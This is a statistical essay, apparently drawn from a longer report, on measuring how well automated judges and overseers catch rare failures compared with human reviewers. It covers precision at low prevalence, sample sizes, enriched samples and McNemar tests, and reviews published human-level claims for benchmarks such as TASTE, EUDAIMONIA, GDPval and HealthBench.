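The judge described earlier, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, caught 9 of the 10 failures in a thousand cases but raised 99 false alarms, so only one in twelve of its 108 flags was right. Catching the tenth failure would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. Specificity affects precision far more, as the next table shows for a sensitivity of 0.9.

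| Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 cases | Precision at 1% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99 | 8% | 1% |
| 99% | 10 | 48% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% | 47% |

A precision of 8% may still be acceptable. If a person needs five minutes to check a flag, checking 108 flags takes nine hours and uncovers nine failures, which is worthwhile if each failure could do serious harm. Youden's J can't reflect this judgment because it weights sensitivity and specificity equally. At 1% prevalence, one missed failure therefore counts as much as 99 false alarms.

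Agreement can also favor the wrong overseer when failures are fairly common. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024) ran commercial software on the chest X-rays of 1,506 patients at a German hospital and compared its findings with radiologists' final readings. The table combines their published figures with others calculated from their counts.

| Finding | Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | False alarms per 1,000 patients | Precision |
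|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 20.6% | 90% | 0.63 | 54% | 4 | 97% |
| Lung nodule | 5.6% | 88% | 0.41 | 90% | 115 | 31% |
| Fracture | 6.5% | 86% | 0.39 | 85% | 125 | 31% |
| Pneumonia | 11.9% | 82% | 0.46 | 93% | 170 | 39% |

Raw agreement and kappa are both highest for fluid around the lung, which the software missed in almost half of the patients who had it. Small amounts of fluid show up best in a side view, but the software relied mainly on the front view. Raw agreement is lowest for pneumonia, where the software missed the smallest share of cases. The agreement figures would mislead a hospital that wanted software to catch what its radiologists miss.

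### How many true failures a test needs

However many ordinary cases a test includes, only the true failures provide evidence about sensitivity. An overseer with 95% sensitivity would catch all of n failures with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59, where it is 0.048. Catching 59 of 59 failures therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that sensitivity is at least 95%. At the same confidence level, catching 20 of 20 supports a claim of only 86%, and a claim of 99% requires catching 299 of 299.

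At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 5,900 cases contains 59 failures on average. About half of such samples would contain fewer, so researchers would need about 7,300 cases to be 95% sure of getting at least 59.

A test that allows no misses can also easily reject a good overseer. Researchers can allow a few misses if they collect more failures to test on, but they have to fix the number of allowed misses in advance.

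| Misses allowed | True failures needed | Random cases at 1% prevalence | Chance that an overseer with 99% sensitivity passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 5,900 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 9,300 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 12,400 | 87% |

Someone also has to find the failures, including those the overseer didn't flag. Checking only the flagged cases gives the overseer's precision but doesn't show how many failures it missed. Suppose it flags 1,080 of 10,000 cases, and reviewers confirm that 90 of the flags are right. They then check 500 random cases from the 8,920 it left unflagged and find no failures. The true failure rate among unflagged cases could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 53 missed failures and a sensitivity of only 90 / 143 = 63%.

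False alarms are much easier to measure. Because failures are rare in ordinary use, reviewers can check only the flagged cases and divide the number of wrong flags by the total number of cases.

### Enriched samples

To avoid checking thousands of ordinary cases, researchers often build an enriched sample, with a much larger share of failures than the overseer will see in use. With 100 failures and 100 ordinary cases, they can estimate sensitivity fairly well. But kappa and precision from this sample don't apply to ordinary use, because both fall as failures become rarer, as the earlier prevalence table showed. Researchers can at least recalculate precision using the real prevalence.

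The recalculation is only as accurate as the estimate of specificity, and an enriched sample usually has too few ordinary cases to estimate specificity well. An overseer that raises no false alarms on 100 ordinary cases could still have a false-alarm rate of 3%. At 1% prevalence and a sensitivity of 0.9, that rate would produce 29 false alarms per thousand cases and a precision of 24%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 ordinary cases without a false alarm.

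The formulas for sensitivity and specificity don't include prevalence, but both values depend on which failures and which ordinary cases are in the sample. Suppose an overseer catches 98% of blatant failures and 60% of subtle ones. If 90% of the failures in the test are blatant, the overseer's measured sensitivity is 94%. If only half are blatant in real use, sensitivity falls to 79%. Researchers who report the two kinds separately can calculate sensitivity for any mix, if they have collected enough subtle failures.

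Ordinary cases vary in the same way. The X-ray software sometimes mistook nipple shadows and catheters for lung nodules, so testing it only on clean images from healthy people would have overstated its specificity. Kromrey and her co-authors used consecutive patients for this reason. They note that most earlier studies of such software relied on enriched datasets.

### The overseer and people on the same failures

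A sensitivity of 80% might be poor for one kind of failure and better than any person achieves for another. So to claim that an overseer is as good as human reviewers, researchers need to test both on the same verified failures.

| | Person catches it | Person misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer catches it | 75 | 11 | 86 |
| Overseer misses it | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

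McNemar's test uses only the 13 failures that either the overseer or the person caught, but not both. If the two were equally good, each of these failures would be equally likely to have been caught by either one. A split at least as uneven as 11 to 2 would then have a probability of 0.022, so the overseer's lead is unlikely to be luck. If researchers treated the results as two separate samples of 100, they would ignore that most failures were easy for both or hard for both, and the p-value would be about 0.10.

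The overseer may still be worse even if McNemar's test finds no significant difference, so a claim of equal performance needs a non-inferiority margin here too. If the two are equally sensitive and disagree on 13% of failures, researchers would need about 320 verified failures, far more than the 59 above, for an 80% chance of ruling out a shortfall of 5 percentage points in sensitivity. At 1% prevalence, that means finding every failure in about 32,000 random cases.

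The comparison also has to include ordinary cases, because an overseer can catch more failures by flagging more cases. If the overseer produces a suspicion score, researchers can set the threshold so that it raises as many false alarms as human reviewers do, and then compare sensitivities. The reviewers should work at their usual pace. If they know that half the cases are failures, they may be more alert than they would be on an ordinary day, when one case in a hundred is a failure.

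### What human labels can't certify

Using people's own labels as the reference would be much cheaper, but it doesn't suit an overseer meant to catch what people miss. For example, human reviewers might check 10,000 cases containing 100 true failures, catch 60 of them, and raise no false alarms. Three overseers check the same cases.

| | Copying overseer | Better overseer | Noisy overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
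| Failures that people also caught | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Failures that people missed | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Kappa with people's labels | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True sensitivity | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The copying overseer agrees perfectly with people's labels but adds nothing to what people already do. The better overseer gets the same score as the noisy one because both flag 30 cases that people passed. No statistic calculated from the overseer's and people's labels can distinguish the two. Someone has to look at those 30 cases and find out what happened. Adding reviewers to the panel helps only if the new ones catch some of the 40 failures that the others missed.

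### Where the truth can come from

Researchers can plant faults, as *LongEval* did with errors in summaries. They then know where the faults are, can make as many as they need, and can test people and the overseer on the same ones. But they can plant only the kinds of fault they think of, and a planted fault may be easier to spot than a natural one.

In other cases, later events such as a biopsy after an X-ray or a crash after a code review reveal the truth. These failures are real, but they can take a long time to emerge, and some never do. The evidence is also biased if only flagged cases get a follow-up, because a failure that everyone missed then goes into the data as an ordinary case.

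Experts can also review the cases again with more time and better information. This works best if they don't know who flagged what and they check a random sample of cases that nobody flagged. In the chest X-ray study, two specialists re-read only the images on which the software and the original report disagreed, and they could see the software's output. The software and the original report had both found no nodule in about 1,250 patients, and nobody checked those patients' images again. If 2% of those patients had a nodule, the software's sensitivity would drop from 90% to 70%.

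Estimating the number of missed failures from the overlap between two reviewers' catches gives too low a number when some failures are hard for both. The method resembles how biologists estimate fish populations by catching, marking and releasing some of the fish, and it assumes that the reviewers' misses are independent. In the table of 100 failures, the person caught 77, the overseer caught 86, and both caught 75, so the estimated total is 77 × 86 / 75, or about 88. They found 88 between them, which would mean they missed none, but they missed 12.

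Even careful expert answers can be wrong. TheoPhysEval, which Tabarrok (2026) discusses in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, is a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with checkable answers. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, but several of these were first marked wrong, until it turned out that the model had found mistakes in the human solutions. When an overseer disagrees with the reference answer, researchers should therefore check the reference too. They should also check a sample of cases where the two agree, because rechecking only disagreements can raise the overseer's score but never lower it.

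### When human judgment is the only reference

Some failures can't be verified in any of these ways. An overseer of AI safety research may have to recognize proposals that aren't worth pursuing, but the value of a research direction might not be clear for years, if ever. Anthropic argues that human judgment must be the ground truth for such tasks.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built a benchmark on this basis. Ten safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers rating each proposal. Each researcher then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards, they matched 68% of the time on labels the researcher was strongly confident about. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs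 of proposals that one strongly confident researcher scored at least 2 points apart. Other researchers' scores supported these labels an estimated 77% of the time, while the best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of them.

With 92 pairs, the standard error of that 60% is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 5.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from 50% to 70%. The human figure comes from 85 pairs and has an interval from 68% to 86%. The gap of 17 points is probably real, but it could be from about 4 to 31 points. These intervals are too narrow, because the 92 pairs use only 50 proposals and some proposals appear in ten pairs.

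The benchmark is too small to rank the models. If 19 models had guessed independently, we'd expect the best to score about 60% and the worst about 40%. The actual scores ranged from 41% to 60%. Fable 5 may still have some skill. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

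The models and the people also did different tasks. The researchers had discussed the proposals with a partner, whereas the models judged alone. In an online exchange about *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Fable 5 was correct on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which leaves only about 4 correct out of the 18 pairs that answered the same prompt. The instructions were to ignore how well a proposal fitted its prompt, but the models seem to have given this a lot of weight, and hiding the prompt raised their accuracy on those pairs by 17 points. Some of the gap may therefore come from the models judging fit to the prompt rather than from poor judgment of research.

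Each label in TASTE is one person's preference, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92. A model with better judgment than that researcher would lose marks wherever the two disagreed, just like the better overseer in the table. A larger benchmark would narrow the intervals, but its labels could still be individual preferences. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 machine-learning proposals for *SoundnessBench*, reconstructed from conference submissions, enough to estimate an accuracy to within about 3 points. They audited the proposals against the original papers, but the labels are reviewers' soundness scores, not verified errors.

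Research judgment can sometimes be tested against results instead of expert opinion. *TasteVal* (2026) measures AI systems' judgment about experiments on tasks for which human experts provide a baseline. Judging experiments differs from comparing safety proposals, but a model scored against experimental outcomes can outperform the experts, which would be impossible if it were scored on agreement with their opinions.

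## Do published claims of human-level judging hold up?

Few claims that an automated judge matches people rest on verifiable outcomes. Most compare the judge's agreement with people to the agreement among people. The best-known claim, for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, holds up in the sense that GPT-4 agrees with a person about as often as a second person does, although its agreement is over 80% only when ties are excluded. Newer claims differ in who the people were, how ties were counted, whether the judge and the people were scored against the same kind of reference label, and how large a shortfall in the judge's performance the data can rule out.

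### Chatbots that encourage attachment

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) tests whether chatbots flatter users, hide that they are AI or offer themselves as a substitute for human company. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.6, decides whether a response breaks a given rule, so there are no ties. Six annotators worked in three pairs to label 90 responses, with two human labels per response. The judge agreed with individual annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (kappa 0.71), and the annotators agreed with each other in 88.9% of 90 comparisons (kappa 0.76). The paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with one another.

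The comparison is like for like, because both figures measure agreement with one person. A simple calculation shows how precise it is:

difference = 86.7 − 88.9 = −2.2 points

standard error = √(0.867 × 0.133 / 180 + 0.889 × 0.111 / 90) = 4.2 points

The 95% interval runs from about 10 points worse than a person to 6 points better.

This interval treats all 270 comparisons as independent, but they come from only 90 responses. When two people give the same yes-or-no label, the judge agrees with both or neither, and when their labels differ, it agrees with exactly one. The published percentages therefore determine the following counts.

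| | Responses | Judge's agreement minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 73 | 0 |
| The people agree and the judge dissents | 7 | −1 |
| The people disagree | 10 | +0.5 |

The average is (−7 + 5) / 90 = −2.2 points, as before, but the interval narrows to between 9 points worse and 4.5 points better, because an easy response raises both figures. Clustering by annotator widens the interval. The three pairs gave differences of −3.3, −5.0 and +1.7 points, and an interval based on the variation between them runs from 11 points worse to 6 points better. Three pairs are hardly enough to calculate an interval, but a claim about people in general, rather than these six annotators, has to allow for this variation.

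Huang and colleagues then ran a larger study with 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine rules, and compared three judges with the annotators. The intervals below use the same method as the table of counts.

| Judge | Agreement with one person | Agreement between two people | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 86.7% | −10 to +1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.4% | 86.7% | −13 to −1 |
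| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 86.7% | −22 to −8 |

On these responses, GPT-5.4 agrees with people less well than they agree with one another. The same is probably true of Gemini, although it matched Claude's 86.7% exactly in the first study. Whether Claude agrees with people as well as they agree with one another is still unsettled. Combining the two studies gives Claude a shortfall of 3.7 points, with an interval from 8 points worse to just under 1 point better, so a 10-point shortfall is unlikely but a 5-point shortfall is quite possible. If Claude were really equal to a person, a study would need about 320 responses with two labels each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point shortfall.

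The claim is also limited because the annotators belonged to the researchers' own group, and the team had revised the rules until Claude's verdicts matched the team's own reading of them. This may explain some of Claude's lead over the other two judges. The pooled results also hide Claude's lower agreement with people on flattery. Two people agreed on 90% of those responses, but Claude agreed with a person on only 70%, and the other judges did worse.

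The paper has good evidence that its ranking of chatbots doesn't depend on the choice of judge. When all three judges scored the same responses, the rank correlation between any two of their leaderboards was at least 0.96. The violation rates did depend on the judge, and those from GPT-5.4 as judge were up to 12.8 points higher than those from Claude. No leaderboard came from human labels, though, so the judges could share a bias that affects the ranking.

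### Comparing professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a slide deck or a legal memo. Experts in each occupation compared the results with a professional's work without knowing which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

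The score is 1 if the person prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the person prefers the professional's. If H is the person's score and A is the grader's, then

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

A tie on only one side therefore earns half credit. The same rule applies to pairs of experts, so this comparison is also like for like.

However, the figures don't show how much of the agreement requires skill. A grader that always preferred the professional's work would agree with humans at a rate of 1 minus the average human score. Experts judged 47.6% of the best model's results to be at least as good as the professional's, so this constant grader would reach at least 52% on that model and more on weaker ones. The constant grader would beat the automated grader if the average human score across all the models was below 0.34. The paper reports that both agreement figures are highest for the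 least capable models, as we'd expect when one answer dominates.

A chance-corrected statistic would help here. Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both have versions for ordered scores, though Patwardhan and colleagues consider these statistics less applicable because the scores in their study are ordered. Their 1 − |H − A| is the observed agreement in a weighted kappa whose penalty is proportional to the difference between the two scores, so only the expected agreement remains to be calculated.

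The grader's figures also exclude 12 of the 220 public tasks because it can't handle them, for example because they require internet access or a programming language other than Python. It agreed less well with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models, so it could distort comparisons between those models and others. The published confidence intervals come from resampling the grades given to each piece of work, not the tasks, so they don't measure how much the figures would change with other tasks.

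Patwardhan and colleagues report that the grader falls 5 points short of experts. They recommend expert comparison as the main method and say that the grader isn't a full substitute. The evidence supports that caution, but it doesn't show that the shortfall is small.

### Grading medical answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, scores chatbots' answers to medical questions against criteria written by physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data used to validate its original grader, GPT-4.1. In that data, 186 physicians gave 60,896 labels to 29,511 pairs of a response and a criterion. Each pair usually had two labels, which conflicted in 22.5% of cases. The grader's macro F1 was 0.709, and HealthBench concluded that the grader agrees with physicians roughly as well as they agree with each other.

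Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "unmet". When one rater serves as the reference for another, each F1 score is the same as the separate agreement on that label that Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended. If both raters use the labels at the same rates, some algebra gives

macro F1 = (1 + kappa) / 2

A macro F1 of 0.50 therefore means no agreement beyond chance. Two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, had a kappa of 0.512 and a macro F1 of 0.756, which fits the formula exactly. The same formula converts the GPT-4.1 grader's macro F1 of 0.709 to a kappa of about 0.42, which looks much less impressive. Macro F1 also depends on prevalence, as kappa does.

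*MeditronFO* (2026), which trains open medical models, repeated the validation with an open grader, Gemma-4-31B. The grader's macro F1 against individual physicians was 0.698 (interval 0.692 to 0.705), while physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues on the same items. This is strong evidence for the reproduction claim because the sample is large, the grader and the physicians were scored in the same way, and the whole interval lies above the physicians' score.

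This result is weaker evidence that the grader is right, since a physician's kappa with a colleague is only about 0.34. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that disagreement among physicians caps the grader's score. But the grader has already passed the physicians' figure, and if physicians' mistakes were independent, a perfect grader would reach about 0.79. Some of the disagreement also looks avoidable. Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out information, compared with 13% both where the medicine was uncertain and where there was no uncertainty.

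The comparison can change with the sample. On 52 of the HealthBench conversations, *JHealthBench-L* found that graders reached 0.667 to 0.674, while the physicians reached 0.728 with one another. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, agreement between two groups of physicians depended on which model's answers they were grading. Macro F1 was below 0.6 on about 6% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement and on 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers therefore need to measure the human baseline on the same responses as the judge.

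Good agreement on single criteria also doesn't make scores from different graders interchangeable. *MeditronFO* graded answers from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and compared the results with the company's published scores for that model.

| Grader | All of HealthBench | Hard questions | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 22.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9% | 34.4% | 84.2% |
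| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3% | 50.2% | 90.1% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemma have almost the same macro F1, but their scores differ by up to 12 points, in opposite directions on different parts of the benchmark. OpenAI generated its own set of answers, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because even its run with more reasoning scored only 57.6% overall. The validation covers only the 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations, while most of the discrepancy in Gemma's favor comes from criteria each written for a single conversation. A newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases with their own criteria and, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), adjusts scores for response length. The older validation therefore can't certify a grader for it.

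Some later benchmarks use more lenient comparisons. *JHealthBench-L* scores its graders against labels that physicians settled after reviewing disagreements, but its reference line is 0.756, the agreement between two physicians before that review. The same physicians score 0.858 and 0.898 against the settled labels, which their own labels helped determine.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) accepts a grader if its 95% interval includes the reviewers' average macro F1, even if the grader scores below that average. This rewards small studies, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval that is more likely to include the average. In a non-inferiority test, by contrast, a wider interval makes passing harder.

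### What a median of 0.83 leaves out

The healthcare review by Li and colleagues covers 134 studies and reports a median raw agreement of 0.83 across 13 of them (range 0.66 to 0.96). This fairly high figure can't show whether judges match experts, because the review doesn't compare it with the experts' agreement with one another. The review's coding scheme records whether a study compared its judge with experts but has no field for a human-human baseline, so it is unclear from the review how many of the 13 studies had one. Among the papers it cites, *LiveMedBench* (2026) does measure agreement between two physicians, on 50 cases. Studies whose judges failed validation may also be less likely to be published, which would raise the median.

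One study in the review reports raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 for a judge of simulated conversations about hospital discharge. Li and colleagues attribute this gap to one category dominating the labels. The two figures imply that expected agreement was

(0.80 − 0.59) / (1 − 0.59) = 0.51

Two equally common labels would produce chance agreement of 0.50, so if the labels were binary, the gap could arise without a dominant category. With more than two labels, chance agreement would reach 0.50 only if some labels were more common than others. Either way, a kappa of 0.59 doesn't show that the judge was worse than an expert, because the experts' kappa with one another might have been no higher.

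In the same review, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when checking medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered them. A study that tested only the original concepts would have certified a judge that did badly on the altered ones.

Li and colleagues conclude that judges should complement clinical experts rather than replace them. The evidence supports using judges to screen large numbers of outputs on well-defined tasks, provided that each use is validated separately. The median does not show that judges perform at expert level, though that claim could still be true.

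### Thresholds from essay scoring

Testing organizations had to certify automated essay scorers long before language models became judges. In 2012, David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer published a set of criteria that researchers still use. As Kishore lists them, they require

- a correlation and a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.70 with human scores
- a weighted kappa no more than 0.10 below the one between two people, a difference called degradation
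- a difference between the average automated and human scores of at most 0.15 standard deviations

Quadratic weighting makes the penalty for a miss grow with its square. A miss by one point costs 1, a miss by two costs 4 and a miss by five costs 25. Then

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − observed average penalty / expected average penalty

The expected penalty is the average penalty when human and automated scores are paired at random. It equals the variance of the human scores, plus the variance of the automated scores, plus the squared difference between their averages.

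People give the four essays from the first section 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Every score is off by one point, so the observed penalty is 1. The expected penalty is 1.25 + 1.25 + 1 = 3.5, and the weighted kappa is 1 − 1 / 3.5 = 0.71. The judge passes this criterion and the one for correlation, even though none of its scores match the human ones. It fails only on the difference in averages, which is 0.89 standard deviations. Without that third criterion, the standard would accept a judge that scores every essay one point too high.

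The threshold for correlation is 0.70 because below it, the automated scores account for less than half of the variance in the human scores (0.70² = 0.49). The 0.10 limit on degradation rules out a scorer that just reaches 0.70 on a task where two people reach 0.85. Neither value is necessarily right for a particular exam, because the acceptable error depends on what happens to a student who gets the wrong score.

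The main technical objection is that these statistics penalize a scorer for noise in the human ratings. In 2020, Anastassia Loukina and colleagues argued for a measure called PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, which estimates how well a scorer predicts the score an essay would get from averaging very many raters:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error against true scores / variance of true scores)

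Researchers can estimate a scorer's error against the true scores, which nobody observes, if at least some essays have two independent ratings. They use those ratings to estimate how noisy one rating is, then subtract this noise from the average squared difference between the scorer and the raters.

| | Careful raters | Noisy raters |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true scores | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Noise variance of one rating | 0.5 | 1.0 |
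| Average squared difference between the scorer and one rating | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Scorer's correlation with one rating, if it predicts as well as it can | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| PRMSE | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The scorer's error against true scores is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 with the first panel and 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2 with the second, so PRMSE is the same. The correlation passes the 0.70 threshold with the first panel and fails with the second, although the scorer hasn't changed. PRMSE is therefore better for comparing scorers across exams. Like the other statistics based on human ratings, it can't detect errors that all the raters share.

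Kishore's simulated models met the 2012 criteria despite their bias towards long responses. The simulated people would have failed the absolute threshold, since their weighted kappa with one another was only 0.63. Noisy raters make that threshold harder to reach but can make the degradation limit easier to meet.

These criteria are useful for checking the newer claims because the criteria came first. With yes-or-no labels, every disagreement is the same size, so weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa.

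| Judge | Kappa with people | Human-human kappa | At least 0.70? | Degradation at most 0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first *EUDAIMONIA* study | 0.71 | 0.76 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second *EUDAIMONIA* study | 0.65 | 0.73 | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.4, second *EUDAIMONIA* study | 0.44 | 0.73 | No | No |
| Gemma-4-31B, HealthBench | about 0.40 | about 0.34 | No | Yes |

Claude passes both criteria in the small study but only one in the larger study. Gemma fails the absolute threshold, although it agrees with physicians more than they agree with one another. That failure is a good reason not to treat Gemma's label or a physician's as the truth about a single answer, but it doesn't count against using Gemma's label in place of one more physician's.

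Failing a criterion such as AltRA-Test doesn't prove that a judge is worse than people. A claim of human-level judging is false when the data contradict it, as they do here for GPT-5.4 and, less firmly, for the models tested on *TASTE*. Claude's results on *EUDAIMONIA* need to be checked with more labeled responses and annotators from outside the research group.
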